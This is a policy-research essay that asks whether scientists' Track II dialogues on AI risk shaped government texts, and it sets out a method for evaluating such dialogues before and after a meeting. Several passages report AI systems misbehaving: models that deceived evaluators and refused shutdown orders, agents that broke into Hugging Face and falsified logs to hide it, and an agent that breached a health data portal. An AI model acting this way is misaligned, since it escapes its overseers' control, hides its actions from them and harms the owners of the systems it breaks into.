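The ministers described risks where the scientists had wanted bans, and they never used the phrase "red line". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* used it in the headline, so a search of news reports for the phrase would find the journalist's wording, not the ministers'.

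The ministers' other wording suggests a different origin. The scientists wrote "replication or improvement", while the ministers wrote "replication and adaptation", a technical term that ARC Evals, an American group that tests models for dangerous abilities and is now called METR, had been using since 2023. Companies and governments were working on the same problems before the Beijing meeting. Anthropic's safety policy of September 2023 included a threshold for early signs of self-replication, and OpenAI's of December 2023 covered cyberattacks, weapons and autonomy. In October 2023 the British government advised companies to set risk thresholds in advance.

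The four matching words are still some evidence of influence. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 10 per cent chance that the Beijing text influenced the paragraph. A drafter who had the text might have used those words 25 per cent of the time. One who had never seen it might have used them 5 per cent of the time, since "without explicit human approval" is an obvious way to qualify a warning about self-copying. The match then raises the estimate to about 36 per cent, or to about 22 per cent if drafters who had never seen the text would have used the words 10 per cent of the time. A draft from February 2024 that already contained the phrase would show that it did not come from the Beijing text.

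Companies made their own promises in Seoul. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, had signed the red lines in March. In May, Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 that signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies promised to define what level of risk is intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. But each company chose its own thresholds, and none had to adopt any of the five red lines. The UK government asked for published safety frameworks from companies "where they have not done so already", which implies that some had started earlier. Zhang could say whether the Beijing meeting influenced his decision to sign the commitments, but his answer would not show whether the dialogues influence governments.

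The ministers planned to have proposals on thresholds ready for the next summit, but that summit, held in Paris in February 2025, ended without agreed thresholds. So even if the scientists did influence the Seoul paragraph, governments did not do what it promised.

### The red lines and China's framework

China attended the ministers' meeting in Seoul but did not join their agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). Any influence on Chinese policy would have to appear in a Chinese text, and the framework is the obvious one to check. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, released the first version on 9 September 2024, six months after the Beijing meeting.

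IDAIS has a stronger claim to influence in China than in Seoul, because its organisers say that senior Chinese officials heard the red lines in person. Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* reposts a newspaper report that called the officials' presence a sign of "tacit official endorsement". The first version of the framework later warned that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself and seek power. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) finds that the framework covers both of the scientists' main fears, weapons misuse and loss of control, and calls for "consensus-based guidelines" on catastrophic risks.

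However, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) says it was written to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which already asked developers to keep AI under human control.

The demand for human control was older still in Chinese policy. In 2021 the expert committee that Xue Lan chairs published ethical norms requiring AI to remain under human control at all times. Xue signed the red lines in Beijing three years later. He could have brought an official Chinese idea to the meeting as easily as he could have taken a foreign one back to his ministry. The framework's first version also included the risk that AI might become self-aware, which was not on the scientists' list.

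The release dates aren't evidence for or against the dialogues' influence. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the framework is updated annually, and the first version came out during China's yearly cybersecurity week. The next two versions did too. A September release will follow any scientists' meeting held in the spring or summer, whatever the scientists discussed.

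Later versions moved closer to the scientists' concerns. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern about loss of control around version 2.0, released in September 2025. Version 3.0, released on 14 September 2026, names models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments, according to Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. The scientists in Shanghai had devoted their 2025 meeting to deception, so the change looks like a success for IDAIS.

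But by 2026 AI models had done some of these things. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* reports that version 3.0 analyzes real cases, including models that deceived evaluators and refused orders to shut down. Drafters who had read about those cases did not need a consensus statement to know that deception was a risk. Much of the rest of version 3.0 has little to do with the scientists. It covers threats to the state's ideology and treats other countries' export controls as a safety risk in their own right.

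Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, guided work on the framework, and names two of the bodies that took part. No IDAIS signatory listed either as an employer. OhmyNews reports that 26 research institutes, universities and companies took part in total. An evaluator should ask for the full list, which would show whether any signatory's institution helped with the drafting.

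The drafters' failure to mention the scientists is weak evidence against the dialogue's influence, because when version 3.0 came out, a Chinese committee would have had little to gain from crediting a dialogue that an American charity runs. That day, the state newspaper China Daily described American executives' calls for slower development as a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The next day, a foreign ministry spokesman cited the new framework when reporters asked about the American warnings (ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026)).

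Chinese advisers do not all favour red lines. In September 2026 Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, argued for graded responses instead of an abstract red line. His institute is a state think tank that foreign analysts link to the Ministry of State Security, so security officials probably listen to him more than to most professors. Still, he is one scholar and does not write the rules. His argument suggests that red lines had become familiar enough in Beijing to be worth opposing, which is a kind of influence, but that they were not settled policy.

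Liu's preference matches what TC260 was already doing. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that monitors Chinese standards, dates the principle of graded governance to 2025, a year before his article. Version 3.0 of the framework has five levels of risk. The committee probably reused its own method, because China has sorted its computer systems into five security levels since 2007 and TC260 writes standards for that scheme. IDAIS could also try to claim credit for the graded approach, because the Venice scientists had proposed light testing for weaker models and stricter checks for any model above an "early-warning threshold".

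The framework is also only guidance. Zhao points out that China's binding duties come from its measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, before the first IDAIS meeting.

The claim that governments adopted the red lines is therefore **contradicted**. Neither text bans the systems the scientists wanted to ban, and in July 2025 the scientists called again for global red lines, which they would hardly have done if they thought governments had already agreed to them. The weaker claim, that the Beijing text contributed some wording to the Seoul statement or to the Chinese framework, is **plausible**. The route to the Chinese framework is better documented, but the Seoul statement's wording is closer to the Beijing text.

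### Brookings, Tsinghua and the Geneva talks

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have held a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) wrote in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that the dialogue "helped lay the groundwork" for the official meeting in Geneva in May 2024, but they give no source. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* makes a looser claim, also without a source, that the dialogue's work helps to inform official discussions.

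Mark MacCarthy has been a non-resident fellow at Brookings, so he has some interest in its reputation. He and Carl Schonander were also arguing for a new round of official talks, and a successful precedent would support that argument. They may still be right, but the claim needs better evidence than their word.

The dialogue's supporters could have made a better case. The dialogue was almost five years old when the delegations met in Geneva. John Allen, then president of Brookings, and Fu Ying, who led the Tsinghua centre, wrote together in 2020 about limits on military AI, when their governments had no official talks on the subject. Tarun Chhabra, who led the White House side of the American delegation, had worked at Brookings and edited a book on China there with Ryan Hass, who takes part in the dialogue. Chhabra's time at Brookings does not by itself show that the dialogue influenced him,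 so an evaluator should ask him what he knew of the talks.

To have prepared the Geneva talks, the participants would have needed to work out something useful to officials by the spring of 2024 and get it to the people arranging the meeting. Those people would then have had to use it in the agenda or in their instructions. The first step is easy to believe, because Hass and R. David Edelman, an American participant who has also worked in government, describe years of discussion about problems that governments had not yet worked through. There is no public evidence that the participants' ideas reached the people arranging the meeting or that those people used them.

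Hass and Edelman's July 2026 conversation about the dialogue, in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), weakens the claim. Hass asked what Edelman would tell people who doubt that outsiders can advance official talks. The 2024 meeting would have been an obvious example, but Edelman instead talked about testing ideas in a setting that governments can disown, and said that a Track II dialogue can't claim more access than an official one.

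Soon afterwards Hass called the Biden administration's one official AI dialogue with China "shambolic". He said it had been "diplomatically unprepared" and that the two sides had arrived with different expectations of the agenda. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that earlier efforts in general turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or were derailed by unrelated disputes.

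Hass's remark is good evidence because it goes against his interest. A participant who thought his dialogue had prepared the Geneva meeting would be unlikely to call that meeting unprepared. He did have some reason to stress the failure, since he wanted officials to prepare more before the next round. A dialogue can also teach one side a lot about the other's thinking even if the diplomats then fail to agree on an agenda. But "groundwork" suggests more than an improved understanding of the other side.

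MacCarthy and Schonander also describe the Geneva meeting as being about military uses of AI. The two governments' public accounts were mostly about AI risks in general, Chinese misuse of AI and American trade restrictions. If MacCarthy and Schonander were wrong about the subject, they are less reliable on how the meeting came about.

The Geneva meeting can be explained without a think tank's influence. Biden and Xi had promised talks the previous November, just after both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which, as Siddiqui and colleagues note, acknowledged that advanced AI could do serious harm. Officials from the two countries then spent the winter arranging the meeting.

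There is a stronger case that the dialogue influenced the Lima commitment on nuclear weapons, which followed six months later and is much closer to its subject. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva meeting with an agreement later that year. But the United States had written human control of nuclear decisions into its policy in 2022, and 12 days before the Geneva meeting an American official publicly asked China and Russia to make the same promise. Washington therefore already had the idea and the wording. The dialogue might have made Chinese officials less suspicious of the request, but only they could confirm that.

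Another possible success came in May 2026, when Trump and Xi discussed new AI talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to make sure "non-state actors don't get ahold of these models", as quoted in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Earlier that year, Brookings had published a report on AI risks from non-state actors, which MacCarthy and Schonander count as progress from the dialogue. But the April release of Mythos had alarmed officials about the same danger, and a Treasury secretary is more likely to have heard about Mythos than about the report.

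Governments can disown these talks by design, as Edelman points out, so the lack of an official's thanks in a public speech is very weak evidence that they had no influence, and the evaluator has to ask privately. The claim that the dialogue prepared the Geneva talks is **unsupported**, and if "prepared" means that the two sides arrived with a common agenda, Hass's account contradicts it. Testimony from a member of either delegation who had used a paper from the dialogue would change the verdict.

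### Venice and the incident channel

The Venice statement asked states to report AI incidents and to plan together for severe ones, and two years later the United States and China agreed on their incident channel. A reader comparing the two texts could conclude that the governments had carried out part of the scientists' plan.

The best support for this comes from China. In April 2025, seven months after Venice, Xi told the Communist Party's leadership that China needed technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. He repeated the point at a conference in 2026, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). (MIRI, an American non-profit that wants an international halt to the most dangerous AI development, compiled such statements to show that China is open to coordination, so its selection favours evidence for that view.) Xue Lan and Fu Ying,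 who both signed in Venice, are well connected in Beijing. If they helped make emergency response a familiar idea there, Chinese officials may have been quicker to accept the channel. But the party's Central Committee had promised oversight of AI safety in July 2024, before the Venice meeting.

The harder problem is that the proposal came from the Americans. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) report in *Before the first AI crisis* that US officials announced plans for an incident line before Trump and Xi met. To have influenced those plans, the Venice idea would have had to reach the Treasury or the White House. This is where IDAIS has the least evidence, with no documented briefing of American officials in Washington.

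The two designs also differ. The scientists wanted an international body, model registration, tripwires and independent audits, while the two governments set up a channel between themselves as part of their trade talks. Only incident reporting is common to both. The scientists also wanted each country to build its own authority before connecting them, but the governments agreed to share reports before they had a regular way of collecting them. Paul Triolo, a consultant who specialises in Chinese technology policy, said after the summit that both governments would still need domestic systems requiring companies to report serious incidents, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

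Incidents explain the channel better. In May, Bessent wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. Australia also reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. By September, the Americans were proposing an alert system for national security incidents. Triolo gives an autonomous agent's unauthorised access to online systems in either country as a likely trigger for a notification, and both incidents fit that description. They can't explain the decision to hold talks, which was made in May before they happened, but they can explain why the talks produced an incident line.

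**Companies** had the best access. Bessent, who led the talks, was already dealing with the three big AI companies in May, when he said they had been "very good partners" to the government. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders published "Pacing the Frontier" on 29 July. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI research, which is very different from asking for a hotline. Trump dismissed the industry's warnings on 14 September, six days before his officials finished their talks with the Chinese. The companies may have asked for an incident line in private, and their lobbying disclosures and meeting records would be worth checking.

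Other scientists were also active. On 16 July a conference of more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, religious leaders and AI company staff, issued the Rome Declaration. Clarke reports that it called for a treaty against the reckless use of AI in nuclear command systems and for the means to monitor and halt self-improving AI systems. Its main demands are closer to the Beijing red lines than to the channel.

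The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has a stronger claim to credit for the channel than IDAIS does. In September 2026 two of its participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, published proposals before the official talks began. Jiang asked for a dedicated US–China military hotline for AI incidents, which is closer to the channel in date and content than anything in the Venice statement. However, the Americans may have drafted their own proposal before they could have read his, and the governments gave the subject to their trade negotiators instead of their armed forces. The Institute for Security and Technology, where Kelly and colleagues work, could also claim credit, because it has its own project on crisis communications between governments.

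The officials may not have needed outsiders to suggest a hotline. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, a few months after the Cuban missile crisis, and Obama and Xi's 2015 agreement on cybercrime included one. A hotline is cheap, requires no concessions from either side, and is a respectable thing to announce at a summit. The officials also had direct contact that summer. Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety* reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, met China's science minister at a G20 meeting shortly before the talks, and that Bessent had discussed AI briefly with his Chinese counterparts.

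The claim that Venice led to the channel is unsupported. The idea existed in Venice and in at least half a dozen other places, several of them closer to the people who proposed the channel. A record showing that an American official had the Venice statement while working on the proposal would be enough to make the claim plausible.

### Ranking the evidence

Each of these claims begins with a similarity between two texts, which is the easiest kind of evidence to find. The list below ranks the kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest, based on how often each would turn up if the dialogue had achieved nothing.

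1. **Shared vocabulary.** Both sides use terms such as "loss of control" or "incident reporting". By 2024 almost everyone who worked on AI safety did, so this is barely evidence.
2. **The right order of events.** The dialogue came first and the policy followed. This can rule a claim out, as with China's binding measures of 2023, but IDAIS meets often enough that most new policies will follow one of its meetings.
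3. **Credit from organisers, participants or friendly writers.** "Helped lay the groundwork" is an example. It becomes much stronger if the speaker loses something by giving the credit, or gives names and dates that an evaluator can check.
4. **Documented access.** A guest list or diary shows that a named official with responsibility for the policy heard the proposal. For the Chinese framework, this would be someone from TC260 or the internet regulator at the briefing of March 2024. The official may still have ignored it.
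5. **Distinctive wording.** The official text repeats something that appeared nowhere else first, such as an unusual definition, an odd number or a mistake. The four words in the Seoul statement are too ordinary to qualify. The differences between the English and Chinese versions of the IDAIS statements could be useful, because a Chinese regulation that repeated a phrase found only in the Chinese version would be hard to explain in any other way.
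6. **Specific public credit from an official.** A minister or negotiator says which proposal the government took and what it changed. General praise for "the scientific community" belongs much lower on the list.
7. **Dated internal papers.** The best are two drafts, one from before the briefing and one from after it, with a covering note that explains the change. For Seoul, the drafts would be from February and April 2024. For the incident channel, the evaluator would need the first American paper that proposed it and the list of sources its author used.
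8. **Dated papers and testimony from officials on both sides.** The evaluator interviews people who worked on the text in each government, separately, and checks their accounts against the papers. Testimony from one side can show that an idea entered that government's position. To show that a dialogue influenced an agreement between two governments, the evaluator also needs someone on the other side to explain why they accepted it, and whether they had heard it from the scientists first.

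## Planning an evaluation before the next meeting

Dated drafts and testimony from officials are the best evidence that a dialogue changed a policy, but it is usually too late to collect them once the policy is out. Evaluators therefore have to do most of their planning in the weeks before a meeting. If IDAIS keeps its recent pace, it could need a plan by December 2026.

Nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation of an AI dialogue, though a funder may have an unpublished one. The nearest thing is *Harnessing the Power of AI* (2026), a report by Globethics, a Geneva-based ethics organisation, on three roundtables it held in 2025 as Track II diplomacy on AI safety. One was a dinner attended by delegates from 12 diplomatic missions, including China's, which Globethics calls "a fruitful exchange of perspectives". The report identifies some speakers only as "Former Minister" or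 "Tech Foundation", which protects them but means outsiders can't ask them about the meetings.

Organisers in other fields publish outside evaluations. For example, *Initiatives of Change International's Trustbuilding Program* (Puljek-Shank and Perry, 2025) evaluates a trust-building programme, and the organisation put the report on its website. The title page quotes a respondent without naming them, so an evaluator can publish a report and still protect respondents' identities.

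### Before the meeting

According to *Track Two Diplomacy*, an article on the findings of a journal issue, each dialogue needs to define more rigorously what it is trying to do and why. An organiser can do most of this on one page. In the example here, 14 scientists from two invented countries, Arden and Belmar, meet on 9–11 March 2027 for an invented dialogue called Lakeside, where they discuss how governments should learn about AI incidents. Costa Rica has proposed that countries make their incident reporting compatible before the real 2027 dialogue, according to a United Nations transcript.

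The Lakeside organisers want governments to require reports of near misses, in which an AI system tries to do something forbidden and a safeguard stops it. A week before the meeting, they and the evaluator fill in this form.

| Entry | Lakeside, 1 March 2027 |
|---|---|
| Claim | By September 2028 both countries will require developers to report near misses, and each will have taken part of its rule from the dialogue |
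| Target offices | The rules team of Arden's AI agency; the standards division of Belmar's technology ministry |
| Present position | Arden: a January draft covers only incidents that caused harm. Belmar: voluntary reports, no draft |
| Forecast without the dialogue | Chance of a near-miss rule by September 2028: Arden 20%, Belmar 10% |
| Starting belief that the dialogue will influence the office | Arden 15%, Belmar 10% |
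| Other possible sources | Aviation regulators, which already collect near misses; UN proposals; AI companies |
| What would count as failure | No near-miss rule, or papers showing that everything in it predates the meeting |
| Evaluation budget | $30,000 of $250,000 |

The organisers name an office instead of a government because somebody in that office will write the rule, and the evaluator can find out who. The evaluator saves copies of the current texts and asks an official in each office to confirm by email that they are the latest versions. If an official refuses, the evaluator learns that a newer draft may exist.

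The forecast is the entry that organisers are most likely to skip. At Lakeside, five forecasters with no ties to the organisers or the funder answer the question as if a snowstorm had cancelled the meeting, and the evaluator takes the median. Nobody can check these forecasts directly, because the meeting does take place. The forecasters therefore also predict four changes that Lakeside will not discuss, such as a shorter deadline or larger fines. If they expect Arden's agency to make one of those changes and it makes three, the agency was more active than they thought, and their 20 per cent forecast for near misses was probably too low as well.

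Allen and colleagues wanted funders to require independent evaluators and to set aside a fixed share of each budget for them, but didn't say how large. Founders Pledge puts the usual cost of a session at between $100,000 and $300,000. Lakeside's $30,000 for evaluation pays for 30 days of an evaluator's time at $800 a day and leaves $6,000 for forecasters and interpreters. The $30,000 is 12 per cent of the meeting's budget, and a cheaper meeting would need a larger share. The funder should pay the whole sum into a separate account at the start, because the last review comes three years later, long after a one-year grant has ended, and everyone involved has reasons to prefer good news.

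### During the meeting

Allen and colleagues thought a short survey before, during and after a dialogue might be enough to measure its early effects, and they drafted one about how participants perceive a conflict. Scientists who already agree about AI need different questions, preferably ones with numerical answers. Lakeside's participants estimate the probability that the other country's government would hear of a serious AI incident within a week of it happening. The evaluator asks the same question of ten comparable scientists who did not attend.

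| Median answer | Before | Last day | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 participants | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| 10 scientists who stayed at home | 30% | Not asked | 35% |

Organisers could report a 20-point rise in confidence on the last day of a dialogue. Suppose half of that rise has gone six months later, much as Fisher and colleagues found in some dialogues between hostile groups, and the confidence of scientists who did not attend has risen by five points. The dialogue could then explain only the remaining five points, which could easily be chance with groups this small. Confidence may also fall. Allen and colleagues mention participants who came away less hopeful of an agreement, and their lower expectations may have been accurate.

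The evaluator has to survey both sides, each in its own language. *Tracking for peace*, by de Vries and Maoz, examines Israeli-Palestinian talks through the experiences of Israeli Jewish participants, so it does not show how the Palestinians saw the same meetings.

Each evening a note-taker lists the day's proposals without saying who made them, and an assistant searches for earlier published versions. Lakeside produces 11 proposals, and the assistant finds eight already in print. One of the three new proposals is a question for the report form, asking whether the AI system tried to hide what it had done. Because this question is distinctive, it is more useful to the evaluator than a popular idea like a 72-hour deadline.

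A list like this will miss a lot. Organisers and participants told Founders Pledge that much of the real progress happens at the bar, and that Chinese participants often read out prepared statements in formal sessions and speak more freely outside them. On the last day, the evaluator should privately ask each participant which idea they expect to take home and whom they expect to tell.

### After the meeting

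The organisers then log every briefing, including uneventful ones. Lakeside's participants give four briefings in Arden and one in Belmar. A typical entry reads: "6 April 2027, deputy head of the rules team, 45 minutes, two participants, left a two-page summary; on 20 April she asked for the technical annex." The organisers keep the officials' names in a confidential file, but the public version still shows that Belmar received far fewer briefings than Arden.

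Paffenholz and Hashem provide a useful worksheet with columns for what the organisers planned and what they achieved, under three questions about transfer: what passed from the dialogue, to whom, and how. Some of its options, such as a draft constitution, don't apply to AI, but others are easy to overlook, such as a participant becoming an adviser to a negotiator. Their interviewers also asked whether ideas had reached people the organisers did not expect. Lakeside's evaluator should ask this too, because a proposal meant for Arden's AI agency may turn up in its defence ministry.

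An evaluator can check public records without relying on anyone's memory. One organisation told Paffenholz and Hashem that it had traced its impact by noting how often a UN envoy referred to its work in his Security Council briefings. The envoy for Syria mentioned his Women's Advisory Board in every statement he made to the Council in 2021. But the board existed to advise him, so he had reason to mention it whether or not it changed his mind.

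The evaluator interviews officials at each review, and at least half of them should have attended neither the meeting nor a briefing. Officials who did not attend are more likely to say that the idea came from somewhere else, or that they first heard it from a colleague who did.

The evaluator conducts three reviews, after 6, 18 and 36 months. The table shows what the evaluator finds in Arden and how each finding changes the estimate of whether the dialogue influenced the rule.

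| Review | Finding | Chance if there was influence | Chance if there was none | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 15% |
| 6 months | The agency asked for the annex | 50% | 25% | 26% |
| 18 months | Arden adopted a near-miss rule in May 2028 | 60% | 20% | 51% |
| 18 months | The form asks whether the system hid what it did | 50% | 5% | 91% |
| 18 months | An internal note of 2 March 2027 already asks how to detect hidden actions | 10% | 50% | 68% |
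| 36 months | A former official says a colleague brought the question back from the briefing | 30% | 15% | 81% |

The 20 per cent in the third row is the forecast from before the meeting. If the forecasters had said 50 per cent, the same findings would have led to 63 per cent instead of 81. An evaluator who made up the figure in 2028, already knowing that Arden had adopted the rule, could have reached almost any conclusion.

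An organiser who read only the published form would have stopped at an estimate of 91 per cent. The evaluator found the earlier note by asking for papers from before the meeting. The note lowers the estimate a lot but doesn't rule out influence, since the agency may already have had the worry and taken the wording from the scientists. The former official could speak more freely because she had left, which is the main reason for a review at 36 months. But her account was second-hand, so it raises the estimate only from 68 to 81 per cent.

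Before the meeting, the evaluator should write down the percentages for foreseeable findings. Nobody could have foreseen the note of 2 March, so a second person who doesn't know the current estimate should choose the percentages for surprises like that.

Belmar still has no near-miss rule after 36 months. If influence would have produced a rule half the time, its absence lowers the evaluator's probability that the dialogue influenced Belmar from 10 per cent to about 6. The claim was about both countries, so the result for Belmar is enough to make it fail, even though the evaluator thinks Lakeside probably influenced Arden.

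Organisers with several proposals of similar merit could draw lots to decide which to present first. With eight proposals, they could brief officials on four straight away and withhold the other four, in print as well as in person, for six months. If the briefings had no effect and the office took up three proposals in that time, the chance that all three were among the four briefed would be one in 14. This would test the briefings, not the dialogue as a whole. It would also delay some good advice, and scientists who think a danger is urgent may reasonably refuse.

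### Evidence that nobody may quote

Organizers of most unofficial talks promise participants that nobody will reveal who said what, and evaluators must keep that promise too. Paffenholz and Hashem identified their 31 interviewees by random numbers instead of names. Because most had asked for anonymity, the report also omits how many were officials and how many were funders. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a hopeful remark came from a negotiator or a funder.

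Some people who work on such talks doubt that anyone can trace the talks' effects. One told Paffenholz and Hashem that an idea goes through too many versions for anyone to say it came from a particular dialogue. Another would accept monitoring as long as it didn't endanger participants. Lakeside's scientists face less danger than Syrian activists, but a Belmar scientist could lose her job if her private criticism of a ministry became public.

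Officials may also understate or overstate influence. A minister may deny that foreign scientists influenced a rule because the opposition would attack him for it, or praise them because expert support makes the rule look better. Suppose an evaluator thinks influence is as likely as not, and that officials deny it 40 per cent of the time when it happened and 70 per cent of the time when it didn't. A denial then lowers the estimate only from 50 to 36 per cent.

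Asking better questions helps more than doing more interviews of the same kind. The evaluator should first ask the official where the idea came from, without mentioning the dialogue, and then ask which draft it first appeared in and who was in the room. Later, the evaluator can show the official a list of possible sources that includes one report published after the rule was finished. If the official credits that report, they are probably crediting the other sources out of politeness too.

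Some evidence will still be too sensitive to print, and there are several ways to preserve it, all with costs.

The evaluator deposits the form, the list of proposals and the briefing log under seal with a lawyer or a university archive on the day each is finished. The evaluator can also publish a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the text. This costs little and proves that the prediction existed in March 2027. An organiser could still seal five different predictions and open only the one that came true, so the lawyer or archive has to publish the number of files it holds. A court could order the files opened, and participants who know this may say less.

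Under **delayed release**, the parties agree to publish the sealed papers after, say, ten years, or once the officials concerned have left office. Historians would benefit most. A funder deciding in 2028 whether to pay for another meeting would get nothing from it, and by 2037 some of the people who could correct a mistake would be unreachable or dead.

One evaluator, bound to secrecy, could read everything, interview anyone they choose and publish only a verdict with a confidence level. The public and two governments that distrust each other would then have to trust that person. Lakeside could instead hire one evaluator from each country and publish both verdicts, even if they disagree. That would roughly double the $24,000 for the evaluator's time, and a government could still press its own citizen to hand over the notes.

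Lakeside's organisers would probably do best to seal the records, publish the findings without names at 18 months, and let the evaluator keep the identities. In all cases, the evaluator should avoid writing down who said what, because a complete file of private remarks by scientists from two rival countries would be valuable to any intelligence service that stole it.

### A log of harms

A dialogue can influence policy and still cause harm, so the evaluator should record harms as carefully as successes. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track 2 Diplomacy*, a summary of its longer report, lists four risks: intelligence gathering, disinformation, other influence operations, and interference with official diplomacy. Organisers should add a fifth risk, that joint statements overstate agreement, because participants can feel pressure to sign and readers can't see that pressure from the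 signatures.

| Harm | What to record | Lakeside's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence gathering | Questions outside the agenda; approaches from strangers afterwards | Two participants report questions about unreleased models |
| False claims about capabilities | The claim, the evidence requested, the reply | A participant says a developer has had no serious incidents; no evidence supplied |
| Influence operations | Drafts or talking points that come from a government | None reported |
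| Overstated agreement | A secret ballot on each recommendation, compared with the signatures | All 14 sign the call for a legal duty; 9 support it in the ballot |
| Confusion of official talks | Whether officials mistook the scientists' position for a government's | A Belmar official thought the proposal was Arden's; corrected after three weeks |

**Intelligence gathering** is hard to classify because organisers expect some of it. People on both sides generally assume that the others will brief their governments. An official who took part in a US–China dialogue on AI and biological risks said that somebody at every meeting was surely collecting information on the Americans, and that this was fine because "We actually want to impart information". It becomes harmful when someone learns something the dialogue was not meant to share. Even safety research can be sensitive. Founders Pledge points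 out that training a model on human feedback can make it both safer and more useful. An empty row in the log is weak evidence that no harm occurred, because a competent spy would avoid detection.

False claims can do more damage than secrets. If a scientist exaggerates what her country's systems can do, the other side may race to catch up. Reassurances need the same caution. Chinese delegates at a nuclear dialogue reportedly said their country would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan. Founders Pledge, which had advised on a grant for those talks, warns against taking such statements at face value. When a participant offers no evidence for a claim, the organisers should say so in their briefings to officials.

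Overstated agreement is the easiest harm to measure and the one organisers have most reason to leave out. Lakeside's statement would be more honest if it said that nine of the 14 wanted a legal duty and the rest preferred a voluntary scheme. The evaluator should also have someone translate each language version back into the other before anyone signs, because the English and Chinese texts of the IDAIS statements differ so much.

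Checking for **confusion of official talks** requires interviews in both foreign ministries. The Belmar official's mistake lasted only three weeks, but it may help explain why Belmar did nothing about near misses. Allen and colleagues warn that badly coordinated talks can take attention from official ones, and that a leaked proposal can distract negotiators. The US Logan Act of 1799 makes some unauthorised negotiations with foreign governments a crime. Prosecutors have almost never used it, but American participants should know it exists.

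Founders Pledge also recommends six precautions, and an evaluator can check whether the organisers took each one:

- warn participants that the people they meet may report everything to their governments;
- debrief them afterwards about which claims to doubt;
- keep the relevant governments informed;
- choose organisers who are hard to fool;
- put dangerous topics off limits;
- ask for evidence when someone makes a claim about capabilities.

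Lakeside's organisers took five and told only Arden's government about the meeting, which is probably why the Belmar official was confused. Informing both governments also has a drawback, since participants may become more guarded once they know their ministries are watching.

The evaluator can't subtract these harms from the 81 per cent, because the two are different kinds of thing. The report should put them on the same page, so that anyone who quotes the success also sees the harms. The organisers should also decide before the meeting what would make them cancel the next one. For Lakeside, they might choose the arrest or questioning of a participant over something said there, or a formal complaint from either foreign ministry.
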